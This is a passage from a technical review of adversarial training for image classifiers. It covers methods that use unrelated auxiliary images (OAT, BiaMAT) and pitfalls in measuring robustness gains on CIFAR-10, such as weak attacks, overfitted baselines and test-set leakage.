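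Generated images don't have to be selected from a fixed pool. The paper also describes fine-tuning a diffusion model to produce images near the boundary directly, which saves the time of generating millions of images and discarding most of them. The saving could be large. According to the paper, one method by Gowal and others used 100 million generated images to reach about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet 70-16. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues had reached 65.88% with the same architecture and 500,000 Tiny Images. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but it suggests that many of the 100 million images added very little.

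## Using images that share no classes with the task

The easiest images to get, such as house numbers or street scenes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, may show none of the target classes, so a good filter would discard them all. Researchers at Seoul National University have developed two methods that train on such images without pseudo-labels.

### Pseudo-labels without a right answer

A CIFAR-10 classifier given a picture of the house number 7 must label it as one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. Suppose it picks "truck" because of a dark vertical edge. The training data has no correctly labeled sevens to counteract this error, as correctly labeled deer would if some deer were mislabeled. Robust self-training therefore teaches the network to predict "truck" for pictures with such edges, even under attack. The network may become more stable, but it also learns an arbitrary rule that can cause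 it to misclassify real trucks and birds.

Lee and Lee (2022), in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, ran robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with pseudo-labeled images from CIFAR-100, Places365 (a collection of scene photographs) or ImageNet. TRADES without extra images reached 53.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell to 50.8% with CIFAR-100 and 52.8% with Places365, which are clear cases of negative transfer. It was 53.8% with all of ImageNet, which does contain some of CIFAR-10's classes.

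The CIFAR-100 images harmed classification rather than stability. Clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 3.1, so the gap between them, the boundary error, stayed at about 32%.

Carmon and colleagues saw no such loss in adversarial training when all their extra images were random Tiny Images. Repetition may explain the difference. Lee and Lee filled half of each batch with auxiliary images, so each of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images appeared as often as a CIFAR-10 image, and the network had many chances to memorize their meaningless labels. Carmon and colleagues had ten times as many random images, so each appeared far less often relative to the labeled ones. They also used a much smaller network.

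### A target that favors no class

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, avoid arbitrary labels by giving every unrelated image the same target, an equal probability for each class. For CIFAR-10, this target u is 0.1 for all ten classes. Their method, out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT), minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\tilde x+\delta,u)\Big]$$

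where x̃ is an unrelated image and w sets the weight of the unrelated images. The loss for an unrelated image is the average of −ln p over all ten classes. Its lowest possible value is 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. If an attack raises "truck" to 0.7 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the loss is 3.10. The attack therefore looks for perturbations that make the network confident about some class, and the update reduces that confidence.

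In OAT, half of each training batch consists of labeled images and half of unrelated ones. The baseline models trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so they processed twice as many labeled images as the OAT models. Lee and colleagues note that Augustin and others published a nearly identical method in 2020. That method was meant to stop networks from being overconfident about unfamiliar images, whereas OAT is meant to improve accuracy on the target task.

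### Features that unrelated images might share

The theoretical argument for OAT divides the features a network can detect into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature, such as the shape of a deer's antlers, still indicates the class after a small perturbation. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, also correlates with the class, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Images of house numbers may contain the same faint textures even though they show no deer. To support this idea, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Naseer and others in which a network trained to produce perturbations on paintings, cartoons or medical images could also fool a classifier of ImageNet photographs.

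The model has two classes, one robust feature, z₁, and non-robust features z₂ to z_{d+1}. In the target data, z₁ has mean y and every other feature has mean ηy, where y is the label, +1 or −1. In the unrelated data, z₁ has mean zero and every other feature has mean ηq, where q is a hidden sign unrelated to the task. The classifier is a logistic regression that starts with all its weight on the non-robust features.

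With only two classes, the uniform target is a probability of 1/2. An attacker who wants to move the output away from 1/2 pushes the non-robust features further in the direction they already point, so their mean becomes (η + λ)q, where λ is the size of the push. The predicted probability is then close to 1 if q is +1 and close to 0 if q is −1, so it differs from the target by about q/2. The gradient for each weight is the feature times this difference. Since q² = 1, the expected gradients are

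$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}\Big]\approx\frac{\eta+\lambda}{2}\ \text{ for } k\ge 2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}\Big]\approx\frac{\lambda}{2}\ \text{ if } w_1>0$$

Gradient descent subtracts these values, so it shrinks the non-robust weights faster than the robust one. If η is 1 and λ is 0.5, the gradients are 0.75 and 0.25. Training on the labeled images must keep the robust weight from shrinking too far, so the balance between the two parts of the loss matters. If w₁ is zero, the unrelated images leave it unchanged.

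The argument assumes that unrelated images have the same distribution of non-robust features as the target images, which is the main point in doubt. It is also about a classifier that relies almost entirely on non-robust features. Adversarial training on the labeled images already reduces this reliance, leaving less for unrelated images to correct.

### Gains from OAT

For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues reversed the filter of Carmon and colleagues. They trained the same kind of eleven-class classifier and kept the million Tiny Images it was most confident belonged to none of the ten classes. They chose images for CIFAR-100 the same way. They also made a task from ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and used the other 990 classes as unrelated images. Each cell below gives accuracy without unrelated images, then with them.

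| Target and loss | Clean accuracy | 100-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.5% → 86.6% | 49.9% → 56.8% | 48.3% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.2% → 86.8% | 55.7% → 59.7% | 52.8% → 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 61.4% → 61.5% | 24.7% → 30.0% | 22.8% → 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.8% → 63.1% | 30.2% → 34.2% | 26.9% → 27.8% |
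| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 82.8% → 81.9% | 48.8% → 59.0% | 48.3% → 53.8% |

Every model gained robustness under both attacks, but the gains were considerably smaller under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, the gain was 6.9 points under the gradient attack and 1.7 under AutoAttack. The ImageNet task had the largest gain, possibly because it had only 9,894 labeled images.

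Lee and colleagues also varied the weight w. As it rose from 1 to 5, accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack increased from 57.5% to 59.5%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which pushes the score of a wrong class above that of the right one, fell from 52.7% to 51.2%. They suggest that unrelated images contain few of the features that this more selective attack uses. Alternatively, the uniform target may make the network less confident, which would weaken an attack based on the ordinary loss without a matching gain in robustness.

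They got similar results with images even less related to CIFAR-10. House numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and photographs of fashion products raised accuracy by 2.9 to 3.5 points under a 20-step gradient attack and by 0.6 to 1.1 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They did not report AutoAttack results for these sets. When Lee and Lee later trained on house numbers with the uniform target, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5%, the same as without them. The small gain from house numbers therefore probably disappears under a stronger attack.

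On a harder task, classifying ten dog breeds from ImageNet, adding unrelated scene photographs raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 16.2% to 22.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 53.6% to 50.5%. With other ImageNet classes as the unrelated images, clean accuracy fell to 48.2%.

### Adding unrelated images to relevant ones

Lee and colleagues expected OAT to help less once the network also had relevant images, because those images help the network learn robust features and ignore non-robust ones. They found that OAT still improved robust accuracy under the 100-step gradient attack when training included up to 500,000 pseudo-labeled Tiny Images, and that it improved the full robust self-training method. They think the uniform target may reduce the effect of wrong pseudo-labels.

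The improvement may also come from a change in the batches. Lee and colleagues made room for 64 unrelated images in each batch by cutting the labeled images from 128 to 64, and kept all 128 pseudo-labeled images. Gowal and colleagues gained about a point of robust accuracy from a similar cut in the share of labeled images, without any unrelated images. A baseline with 64 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled images per batch would show how much of the improvement came from this change.

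### BiaMAT

OAT treats every auxiliary image as useless for recognizing the target classes. This wastes information when the auxiliary set is ImageNet, where learning to distinguish wolves from foxes may help a network recognize dogs. Lee and Lee's method, biased multi-domain adversarial training (BiaMAT), also uses the auxiliary dataset's labels, so it can use any public labeled dataset but not unlabeled images.

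The network has one set of layers, g, that computes features for all images, followed by two separate output layers. One of these, f_pri, predicts the target classes, and the other, f_aux, predicts the auxiliary classes. Training has four steps:

1. Train on the labeled target images alone for five passes through the data.
2. Average the network's highest class probability over a batch of target images, and multiply by a factor π to set a confidence threshold. If the average is 0.6 and π is 0.55, the threshold is 0.33.
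3. In each later batch, compute every auxiliary image's highest probability among the target classes. Images at or above the threshold go into the set H, and the others go into the set U.
4. Train the images in H with their own labels through f_aux, and those in U with the uniform target through f_pri.

The total loss is

$$\ell_{\text{target}}+\frac{w}{m}\Big[\sum_{H}L_{\text{rob}}(f_{\text{aux}}\circ g,\tilde x,\tilde y)+\sum_{U}L_{\text{rob}}(f_{\text{pri}}\circ g,\tilde x,u)\Big]$$

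where ỹ is the auxiliary image's own label, m is the number of auxiliary images in the batch, and L_rob is any adversarial training loss. A weight w of at most 1 biases training toward the target task.

Lee and Lee justify the uniform target by considering random labels. In their Gaussian model, adversarial training on randomly labeled images still trains the shared layers to ignore non-robust features. The effect on robust features is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out to zero over an infinitely large batch. In real batches it doesn't cancel completely, so they replace the random label with its average, which is the uniform target. As they acknowledge, the model can't explain negative transfer, because it contains no features that only the auxiliary task uses.

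### Results for each auxiliary set

To test whether the selection is necessary, Lee and Lee also trained with each rule applied to every auxiliary image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The first three columns of results are for models trained with plain adversarial training, and the last is for models trained with TRADES.

| Auxiliary set | Own labels for all | Uniform target for all | BiaMAT | BiaMAT with TRADES |
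|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| SVHN | 47.4% | 48.5% | 48.6% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 55.5% |
| Places365 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 49.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 50.3% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 56.6% |

House numbers with their own labels caused a loss of 1.1 points, so correct labels don't prevent negative transfer. BiaMAT removed this loss but gained nothing from the house numbers. On every set, it was less than half a point ahead of the better of the two simple rules. Its main practical benefit is that users don't have to know in advance which rule suits a dataset.

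That benefit depends on π. With TRADES and ImageNet, robust accuracy was between 56.2% and 56.6% for π from 0.45 to 0.55, but dropped to 54.7% at 0.60 and 54.0% at 0.70, almost the same as without auxiliary images. Plain adversarial training was much less sensitive to π.

On CIFAR-100, BiaMAT with TRADES raised robust accuracy from 28.8% to 29.2% using Places365 and to 31.9% using ImageNet. On a task of 100 ImageNet classes, with plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 29.5% to 30.6% using Places365 and to 32.9% using ImageNet's other 900 classes.

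Combining auxiliary sets did not help. Adding Places365 to ImageNet lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 49.6% with plain adversarial training. Lee and Lee think the weaker source dilutes each small batch. In a test with ordinary training, adding noisy CIFAR-10 images to useful clean ones increased the error slightly with batches of 128 but reduced it with batches of 384 or more.

Pre-training, in which a network trains on one dataset before another, also depends heavily on the first dataset. A network that Lee and Lee adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10 reached only 42.4%. Pre-training on ImageNet led to 55.3%, compared with 50.8% for BiaMAT, when both used plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. BiaMAT outperformed pre-training only when combined with TRADES, which did not improve the pre-trained network.

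### How the gains compare with those from relevant images

Relevant images have produced much larger gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, as the following results for TRADES show.

| Auxiliary images | How training used them | Robust accuracy, without → with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 selected Tiny Images (Gowal and colleagues) | Pseudo-labels | 51.9% → 59.5% | +7.6 |
| All of ImageNet | BiaMAT | 53.9% → 56.6% | +2.7 |
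| 100,000 ImageNet images most like CIFAR-10 | Pseudo-labels | 53.9% → 56.6% | +2.6 |
| One million unrelated Tiny Images | Uniform target (OAT) | 52.8% → 54.6% | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BiaMAT | 53.9% → 55.5% | +1.6 |
| SVHN | BiaMAT | 53.9% → 53.9% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pseudo-labels | 53.9% → 50.8% | −3.1 |

Unrelated images produced at most about a quarter of the gain from selected Tiny Images. The ImageNet result is higher, but ImageNet is related to CIFAR-10 because it has many classes of dogs, birds and vehicles. BiaMAT selected 50% to 85% of the images in matching classes for training with their own labels, and 29% of the images in other classes. The other classes still supplied at least two thirds of the selected images, because most ImageNet classes don't match. Images of grey whales and docks were often selected, probably because their backgrounds look like those of ships.

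On CIFAR-10, pseudo-labeling relevant images selected from ImageNet worked as well as using BiaMAT on all of ImageNet, and required no ImageNet labels. Robust accuracy was higher with the top 100,000 images (56.6%) than with the top 500,000 (55.6%). On CIFAR-100, however, BiaMAT did 1.3 points better than the best pseudo-labeled selection.

OAT does badly with the same relevant images. When Lee and Lee assigned the uniform target to the 100,000 ImageNet images most like CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.5%, about 2.4 points below TRADES alone. This is expected, because a uniform target on a picture of a frog trains the network not to recognize frogs.

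The gain from unrelated images also shrinks when good generated images are available. With a smaller network, Lee and Lee obtained 52.7% using Gowal and others' method of training on generated images, and 53.2% after adding BiaMAT.

### Learned features or regularization?

The gains could come from new robust features that the network learned from the auxiliary images, or only from reduced overfitting. Lee and Lee tested this most directly by comparing true labels with uniform targets, which contain no information about an image's class. With CIFAR-100 and Places365, uniform targets raised robust accuracy more than true labels did, so the gain from these sets can't come from learning the auxiliary classes. With ImageNet, true labels were 0.5 points better than uniform targets, which suggests that some useful features carried over.

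The comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A network has to learn what distinguishes a CIFAR-10 deer from an antelope to be confident about the deer and undecided about the antelope, and that could include robust features. It could tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images without learning anything about deer, which would fit the house numbers' lack of effect. Training on random noise or scrambled photographs with the uniform target would help test this, because such images have no recognizable objects.

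Lee and Lee also looked for learned features by building new training images whose features, as measured by a robust network, matched those of real CIFAR-10 images. They then trained ordinary networks on these images. These networks had 31.8% accuracy under a single-step attack when the robust network had been trained with BiaMAT, and 30.8% when it had not. The results varied by about 1.1 points across five runs, so this is weak evidence that BiaMAT produces better robust features.

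Several of the OAT results look like regularization. In ordinary training with 2,500 CIFAR-10 labels, adding unrelated Tiny Images raised clean accuracy from 65.4% to 72.5%. With all 50,000 labels, accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 95.2%. OAT also kept a network from memorizing randomly assigned labels. It didn't improve ordinary training on the full set of low-resolution dog-breed images, where the difficulty was too little visible detail rather than too few labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that OAT helps against overfitting but not underfitting.

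Regularization without extra images can produce gains of this size. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) softened the labels of CIFAR-10 training images in proportion to how often the network had misclassified them. Robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack rose from 51.8% to 54.0% with plain adversarial training and from 54.1% to 55.2% with TRADES. Spreading the same amount of softening evenly over all images had almost no effect, so reducing confidence across the board is not enough. Their networks and attack differ from those in the OAT experiments, so the gains are only roughly comparable. If adding OAT to this method helped little, that would suggest both mainly prevent the network from memorizing hard images.

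The three papers have overlapping authors, so the AutoAttack results for BiaMAT are not an independent replication of OAT. An independent test would be most informative with a current training method and many generated images, because these reduce overfitting and so leave less for a regularizer to correct.

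## Checking that the gain in robustness is real

A model trained on auxiliary images can score higher than an older one even if the images did not make it more robust. The attack may be too weak, the older model may have overfitted, the new network may be larger, or the auxiliary set may contain copies of the test images. The 2019 CIFAR-10 experiments include examples of all four problems, and some of the resulting errors are as large as the reported gains.

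### Two attacks and two different answers

Uesato and colleagues tested their models and the published TRADES model with a 20-step gradient attack and a stronger one called MultiTargeted. The table shows how many points higher each of their models scored in robust accuracy than TRADES, which used no extra images.

| Tiny Images added | Layers | Lead under the 20-step attack | Lead under MultiTargeted |
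|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 34 | +2.30 | +0.06 |
| 200,000 | 34 | +5.07 | +0.77 |
| 500,000 | 34 | +0.93 | −3.59 |
| 200,000 | 70 | +5.78 | +2.46 |
| 200,000 | 106 | +6.54 | +3.72 |

Under the stronger attack, the clear lead with 100,000 images shrinks to a tie, since the difference of 0.06 points is only six of the 10,000 test images. The small lead with 500,000 images becomes a clear deficit.

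The 20-step attack, a form of projected gradient descent, tends to raise the score of whichever wrong class is gaining fastest, but that class may never overtake the correct one. Suppose the network scores a photograph of a deer 5 for deer, 3 for horse and 2 for dog. The attack raises the score for horse, but horse doesn't overtake deer within the 8/255 bound. A different perturbation of the same size would have put dog ahead, but the attack misses it, so the image counts as robust.

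The MultiTargeted attack runs separately for each of the nine wrong classes. Each run changes the image to reduce the margin, the true class's score minus that wrong class's score, and succeeds if the margin falls below zero. Uesato and colleagues used 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points per class, or up to 36,000 steps per image.

The number of steps explains only part of MultiTargeted's strength. The 106-layer model had a robust accuracy of 63.65% under the 20-step attack, 61.10% under an untargeted attack with 200 steps and 20 starting points, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Untargeted attacks with 100 steps and 1,000 starting points took 25 times as many steps in total as those with 20 starting points, but were slightly weaker.

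Switching to MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of the models trained on Tiny Images by 6.8 to 9.1 points, but that of TRADES by only 4.5. The likely reason is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients lead an attack away from perturbations that would succeed. Uesato and colleagues had generated their training perturbations by lowering the margin, and Gowal and colleagues later tested this choice. Using Tiny Images and plain adversarial training, they measured about 61.5% accuracy under a 40-step attack with either the margin or the ordinary loss. Under AutoAttack and MultiTargeted combined, accuracy dropped to 55.2% with the margin and 58.4% with the ordinary loss. The 20-step attack therefore probably exaggerated the lead over TRADES because of a training choice unrelated to the extra images.

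Uesato and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. They ran an attack that uses no gradients, which was weaker than the untargeted gradient attack, and they found that the gradient attack usually reached similar results from different starting points. Neither check revealed that targeting each class would remove a further 4.8 points.

### AutoAttack

Results are hard to compare across papers when researchers choose their own attack settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every model. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

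Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the bound. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn and uses a variant of the difference of logits ratio, whose untargeted form is

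$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ makes the ratio independent of the scores' scale. If a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers and leaves the ratio at −0.5. But it raises the probability of the true class from 0.87 to almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the ordinary loss then rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model that had 79.67% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

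The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, not counting those with random components. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

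Their results for the CIFAR-10 models from 2019 and earlier show again how much targeting matters:

| Model | Extra data | Untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR | Targeted Auto-PGD with DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 Tiny Images | 60.64% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 106 layers | 200,000 Tiny Images | 62.03% | 56.27% | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks and others | ImageNet, for pre-training | 56.96% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
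| TRADES | None | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Both models trained on Tiny Images stay ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack, Carmon and colleagues' by about 6.5 points and Uesato and colleagues' by about 3. These leads are slightly understated because Croce and Hein attacked TRADES at a bound of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Uesato and colleagues' model is 1.4 points ahead of Carmon and colleagues' under the untargeted attack but 3.5 points behind it under AutoAttack.

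AutoAttack is still used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which applies it to 1,024 validation images per model. That paper also cites an older checklist, which recommends adapting attacks to the defense and checking that each attack has converged. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim that it finds every successful perturbation. The public leaderboard RobustBench accordingly lists each model's best known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

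### An overfitted baseline

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone tends to overfit, so a model trained to the end on only the labeled data is a poor baseline. When Carmon and colleagues trained one with the settings they had chosen for 500,000 extra images, it reached 50.8% robust accuracy under their own attack. With the TRADES settings and early stopping, the same network reached 54.1%.

Carmon and colleagues' model trained with Tiny Images reached 62.5%, which is 11.7 points above the first baseline and 8.4 above the second. Some of the 3.3-point difference between the baselines may come from the other settings rather than from stopping early. Elsewhere in the paper, a labeled-only model with apparently the same settings as the first baseline scores 47.5%, which would make the gain 15 points. They based their main claim on a comparison with the published TRADES model, which gives the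 smallest gain, 7.1 points.

An overfitted baseline can also make a weak method look useful. When Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which masks a random square in each training image, robust accuracy rose from 47.5% to 51.2%. This looks like a good result unless it is compared with the early-stopped model, which reached 54.1%.

Early stopping means saving the network at intervals during training, measuring each saved version's robust accuracy on validation images, and keeping the best. The validation images must be separate from the test images, or the choice will favor a version that happens to do well on the test. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 separate images and applied the same rule with and without Tiny Images, so overfitting late in training does not explain their gain of about 7.5 points.

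Other improvements to the baseline shrink the gain a little further. When Gowal and colleagues averaged the network's weights over recent training steps, robust accuracy rose by 1.41 points without extra images and by 0.73 points with them, so the gain fell from 7.6 to 6.9 points. Training against perturbations of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 similarly left a gain of 7.0 points. The length of training matters even more. Uesato and colleagues found that a shorter schedule improved plain adversarial training by about 3 points, almost as much as their best model's lead over TRADES, so a fair test has to tune the baseline as well as the new method.

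### More images or a deeper network

The best model from Uesato and colleagues led TRADES by 3.72 points under the MultiTargeted attack, but it had 106 layers, compared with 34 for TRADES. Their 34-layer network, trained on the same 200,000 Tiny Images, led by only 0.77 points, so the other 2.95 points came with the greater depth.

These results don't show that the images contributed 0.77 points and the depth 2.95, because Uesato and colleagues did not report a 106-layer network trained without Tiny Images. If such a network had scored no better than the TRADES model, the images would account for all 3.72 points at that depth. They would account for only 0.77 if depth alone had added 2.95. The benefits may also depend on each other, because a deep network may need more images to avoid overfitting, and fitting a large set of images may require a deep network.

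The two models compared at 34 layers also differed in more than their training data. Uesato and colleagues describe their architecture as the same as that of TRADES, but their layers were narrower, so the TRADES network had about one and a half times as many weights. This may have made their lead smaller than it would have been with networks of equal size. The two models also used different losses.

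Larger networks improve robustness even without extra images. Using CIFAR-10 alone, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.9% by switching to a network with five times as many weights. So some of the 2.95-point gain would probably have appeared without Tiny Images.

Separating the two effects requires training a small and a large network, each with and without the extra images. Gowal and colleagues come close to this design. Tiny Images added about 7.5 points to their Wide ResNet 28-10 with TRADES, and 8.7 points to a network with seven times as many weights and several other refinements. Their training settings weren't all identical, but the gain from the images clearly doesn't depend on giving the extra-data model a larger network.

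Leaderboard errors can hide differences in model size. *RobustBench* (2020) lists the model of Uesato and colleagues as a Wide ResNet 28-10, the same architecture Carmon and colleagues used. But its clean accuracy of 86.46% matches that of the 106-layer model, so the listed architecture appears to be wrong.

### Copies of test images

CIFAR-10 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so that collection contains the CIFAR-10 test images and near-copies of them. An auxiliary set drawn from it without checking for overlap can include test images. The pseudo-labeler will label most of them correctly, and the network will then learn to be robust on the same images used to test it.

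Suppose a model is robust on 80% of its training images but on only 55% of new ones. If 4% of the test images leaked into the auxiliary set, measured robust accuracy would be 0.96 × 55% + 0.04 × 80%, or 56%. The leak would add one percentage point without making the model more robust on new images. A stronger attack would not reveal the leak, because the model is robust on many of the leaked images.

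In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images from the unlabeled data, and robust accuracy was about 0.5 to 2 points higher in all their experiments than in the later version. This leakage could raise only their own models' accuracy, because the published TRADES model they compared against had not trained on Tiny Images. An error of 2 points would be more than twice the 0.77-point lead of their 34-layer model.

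For the final version, they compared images using GIST features, which summarize the coarse layout of a picture. They removed every Tiny Image within a distance of 0.28 of a CIFAR-10 test image, about a million images, and then inspected randomly chosen images next to their nearest test images.

Carmon and colleagues compared pixels instead. They removed every image whose ℓ2 distance to a test image was below 2000/255, or about 7.8 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that distance, each pixel value typically differs by 36 steps out of 255. Carmon and colleagues checked by eye that images beyond this distance were substantially different. The cutoff removed about 13.5 million images, 17% of the collection.

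Most of those 13.5 million images can't be copies of the 10,000 test images. Two pictures of small objects against a pale sky can be close in pixel distance even if the objects differ, so the rule probably discarded many useful pictures of airplanes. It could also miss copies that were mirrored or shifted by a few pixels, because either change can alter most of the pixel values in a detailed picture. Such a copy would be nearly as harmful as an exact one, because both groups randomly shifted and mirrored their training images.

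A direct check after training is to recompute robust accuracy for both the model and the baseline without the test images that have a close match in the auxiliary set. The baseline must be measured on the same images because they may be harder or easier than average. If the model's lead shrinks noticeably, leakage may have produced part of it.

### Training time and chance

Models with extra images often train for longer. In their certified experiments, Carmon and colleagues used 156,000 updates with Tiny Images and 19,500 without. They tried training the labeled-only model two and four times as long, and saw no improvement when they evaluated it on a tenth of the test images. The longest run had only half as many updates as the model with Tiny Images, but nothing suggests that more updates would have helped.

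In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the models trained with Tiny Images processed about 20 million images during training, twice as many as the labeled-only models. Each labeled CIFAR-10 image appeared about 200 times in both cases, so the additional images all came from Tiny Images. The labeled-only model reached its best validation accuracy 75 minutes into a 90-minute run, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

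Small differences can also be due to chance. If the variations of 0.23 and 0.25 points that Gowal and colleagues found over ten runs are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The choice of test images adds a standard error of about 0.4 points if the two models get different results on 1,500 of the 10,000 images. With both sources of error, a lead of 0.77 points from single runs is weak evidence of a real gain, but a lead of 7 points can't plausibly be chance.

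Testing on fewer images increases the uncertainty. The model that Hendrycks and others pre-trained on ImageNet scored 52.9% under an attack with 1,000 starting points, measured on a tenth of the test set, where the standard error is about 1.6 points. The same model scored 54.92% under AutoAttack on the full set. The difference of 2 points is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

### Clean and certified accuracy

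Robust accuracy can rise because the model recognizes more unaltered images, even if it is no more stable. At 34 layers, the model that Uesato and colleagues trained with 200,000 Tiny Images beat TRADES by 0.93 points in clean accuracy, which was more than its lead in robust accuracy. Its boundary error under MultiTargeted was 32.5%, slightly worse than the 32.3% for TRADES. Under the 20-step attack, its boundary error was 23.7%, compared with 27.8% for TRADES, which would wrongly suggest that the extra images had made the network much more stable.

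The 106-layer model did become more stable. Of its 3.72-point lead, 1.54 points came from higher clean accuracy and 2.18 from lower boundary error.

The choice of loss also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With Tiny Images, the TRADES model of Gowal and colleagues was about a point ahead of plain adversarial training in robust accuracy but 2.6 points behind in clean accuracy. A researcher who changed both the loss and the auxiliary images could mistake this trade-off for an effect of the images. Keeping the loss fixed and reporting both accuracies avoids this.

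Certified accuracy removes the doubt about whether a stronger attack would succeed, apart from a small sampling error. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that any given certificate was wrong.

A poor baseline can still exaggerate a gain in certified accuracy. The best earlier single model that Carmon and colleagues list had a certified accuracy of 53.9% at an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255, and theirs reached 63.8% with Tiny Images. Their own labeled-only model had already reached 58.6%, so 4.7 points of the 9.9-point improvement came from better training and a different certification method, and 5.2 came from the extra images. Leaked test images would also raise certified accuracy.

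### Changing only the source

These checks help establish whether auxiliary images improved a model. They don't measure the harm from distribution mismatch, because comparing training with and without auxiliary images combines that harm with the benefit of more data. Measuring the harm requires a second model trained on the same number of unlabeled images from the target distribution. The filter, labels, network, loss, training time and attack must stay the same, so that only the source of the unlabeled images changes.

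The closest example is the experiment by Uesato and colleagues with 4,000 labels, in which replacing unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with the same number of Tiny Images lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points.

However, people selected the CIFAR-10 images, while a classifier selected the Tiny Images, so the measured harm from the mismatch includes the effect of different filters. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, even a small change of filter changed the result by 0.7 points. Uesato and colleagues also describe removing near-copies of test images only from Tiny Images. Any such copies among the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images would have made the mismatch look more harmful than it was.

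The attack is a larger concern, since they report this comparison only for the 20-step attack. In their experiments with 34-layer networks, switching to MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy by 6.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the auxiliary set. If the drop varied as much here, the mismatch could actually reduce robust accuracy by about 3 to 8 points. Running AutoAttack on both models would settle this.

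No such comparison exists for the full set of 50,000 labels, because every CIFAR-10 training image is already in use and no more images collected and checked in the same way are available. Researchers can measure the mismatch by withholding some of the labeled images, but the result applies to a task with fewer labels. The main experiments therefore show that the 500,000 Tiny Images help, but not how much more the same number of true CIFAR-10 images would have helped.
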